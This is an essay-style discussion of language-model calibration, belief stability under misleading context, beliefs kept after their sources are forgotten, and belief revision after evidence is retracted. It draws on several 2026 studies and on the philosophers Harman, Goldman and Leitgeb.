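Newer models can still state high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and found that 120 of 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80%. That figure alone doesn't prove poor calibration, because a model that gave every answer 90% confidence and was right 90% of the time would also give its mistakes 90% confidence. But the models were right far less often than their usual 90–100% confidence implied. GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in that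 range, so its stated confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A large gap between confidence and success also appeared in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled about 10% of the conjectures. The selection probably exaggerates the problem, since picking conjectures with high estimates tends to favor those whose chances the model has overestimated. Predicting one's own success is also a different task from judging a learned fact. Still, a model that is well calibrated on test questions may be badly calibrated on harder ones.

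### Whether confident answers survive pressure

Calibration concerns how often a model's answers are right when someone simply asks for them. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading context in the prompt affects confident answers. Qwen3-30B gave the same correct answer in all 30 attempts on 995 questions, but adding misleading context reduced its accuracy on them from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

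The researchers suspected that answers hold up better when the model also knows related facts. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected about eight neighbouring ones, such as things that must be true if the fact is, or other details about the same person. Their measure, neighbour-consistency belief, is

(share of right answers on the fact) × (geometric mean of the shares on its neighbours).

If a model always gets the fact right but gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

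Among facts with perfect agreement, the top 35% by this score held up better than the bottom 35%. When other agents in the prompt pushed a wrong answer, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 16 points on the top group and 26 on the bottom one. For a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, it fell by 11 and 23 points. A training method that rewarded stable answers across contexts made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle.

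A model isn't always wrong to give way when people disagree with it, because their disagreement can be a good reason for doubt. To score well, the model must also answer the neighbouring questions correctly, because a measure of consistency alone could rate a coherent falsehood as highly as the truth.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, avoid outside pressure in their definition and look at the model's other beliefs. They build on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a stable belief stays probable when we assume anything else the believer hasn't rejected. A model may be equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. If it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, the belief about Oslo is more fragile. The stability of a belief P is the share of the other statements x not rejected by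 the model for which

Pr(P | x) > t,

where t is the lowest probability among the statements the model believes. To estimate these probabilities, the researchers trained a probe on the network's internal activity as it processed sentences of the form "Given x, P".

The researchers tested 12 models on city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability alone typically accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. They then compared beliefs with similar probabilities and challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs shifted more on average.

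A model that leans towards 1923 but hasn't ruled out 1932 would therefore have an unstable belief about the bridge, even if it always answered "1923". That instability would be a useful warning. But a stable belief can still be false, because a model that had never seen the archive's page would have no reason to doubt 1923.

### Forgotten sources

People also keep beliefs after they forget the evidence for them. Most people who know the capital of Peru can't say who told them. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people rarely keep track of their reasons, so they would lose nearly all their beliefs if they had to give up every one whose evidence they had forgotten. In his view, a person may keep such a belief until she comes to think her reasons for it were bad.

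Alvin Goldman used forgotten evidence to argue against internalism. In his example, Sally reads in a respectable newspaper that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Goldman thinks her belief is justified, although she can no longer cite any evidence for it. He thinks the belief would be unjustified if she had read the claim in a disreputable tabloid, even though she might notice no difference. An internalist can reply that Sally does have a reason, because she knows that what she seems to remember is usually right.

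On Goldman's view, a date that a model learned from a good archive could stay justified without any record of the archive. But this assumes that training preserves what was on the page, as good memory does. Training also leads models to produce claims that appeared on no page. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in the autumn. Checking whether repeated answers agree would catch this kind of invention, but not a wrong date that the model had learned well enough to repeat every time.

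The internalist's reply suggests using calibrated confidence in place of the lost source. If 80% of the claims a model holds at 80% confidence are true, and the model has access to that fact, it has something like Sally's general reason to trust her memory. One weakness is that calibration describes groups of claims. Suppose a model holds 70 dates at 80% confidence. Of the 40 it learned from archives, 38 are right, and of the 30 it learned from travel sites, 18 are right. Since 56 of the 70 are right, the model is perfectly calibrated on these dates. But its confidence is too low for the dates from archives (95% right) and too high for those from travel sites (60% right).

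A confidence level also can't replace a record of the source when new evidence arrives. If Sally remembers which newspaper ran the broccoli story and learns that it invented its health news, she knows which beliefs to drop. A model that holds 70 dates at the same confidence can't tell from the confidence level which ones came from a newly discredited travel site. By Harman's standard, it is allowed to keep them all, because it can't connect the bad news with any particular belief.

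### When support is withdrawn

Even with all the evidence in view, models often respond badly when part of it is withdrawn. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose the candidate who has priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. In one example, B had priority and the scores were 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. Every model chose B. The researchers then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. B was still the right choice because it had the highest score.

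The models chose correctly only 46.7% of the time in such cases. When another candidate had the highest score, so that the answer should change, they were right 93.1% of the time. They tended to drop the conclusion along with its first reason, without checking whether another reason still supported it. In some written explanations, they seem to have treated withdrawing a candidate's priority as ruling the candidate out.

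Brief reasoning before the second answer raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence added only about three points on average across four sets of tasks. On two sets of logic problems, the models again did worse when the answer should stay the same, but on a set about tracking changing situations, they did slightly worse when it should change. Fine-tuning on the task helped much more, though the improvement carried over only partly to other tasks.

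Older AI programs called truth maintenance systems avoid this mistake by recording the reasons for each belief, so they can work out what still follows when one reason is withdrawn. The models in the experiment had no such record, but they could look back at the scores in the conversation. A model has less information to check when it learned the evidence in training. Suppose it learned another bridge's date from a travel site and an engineer's report, and the travel site then withdraws the date. The report may be enough to support the date, but the model can't reread either page to find out.
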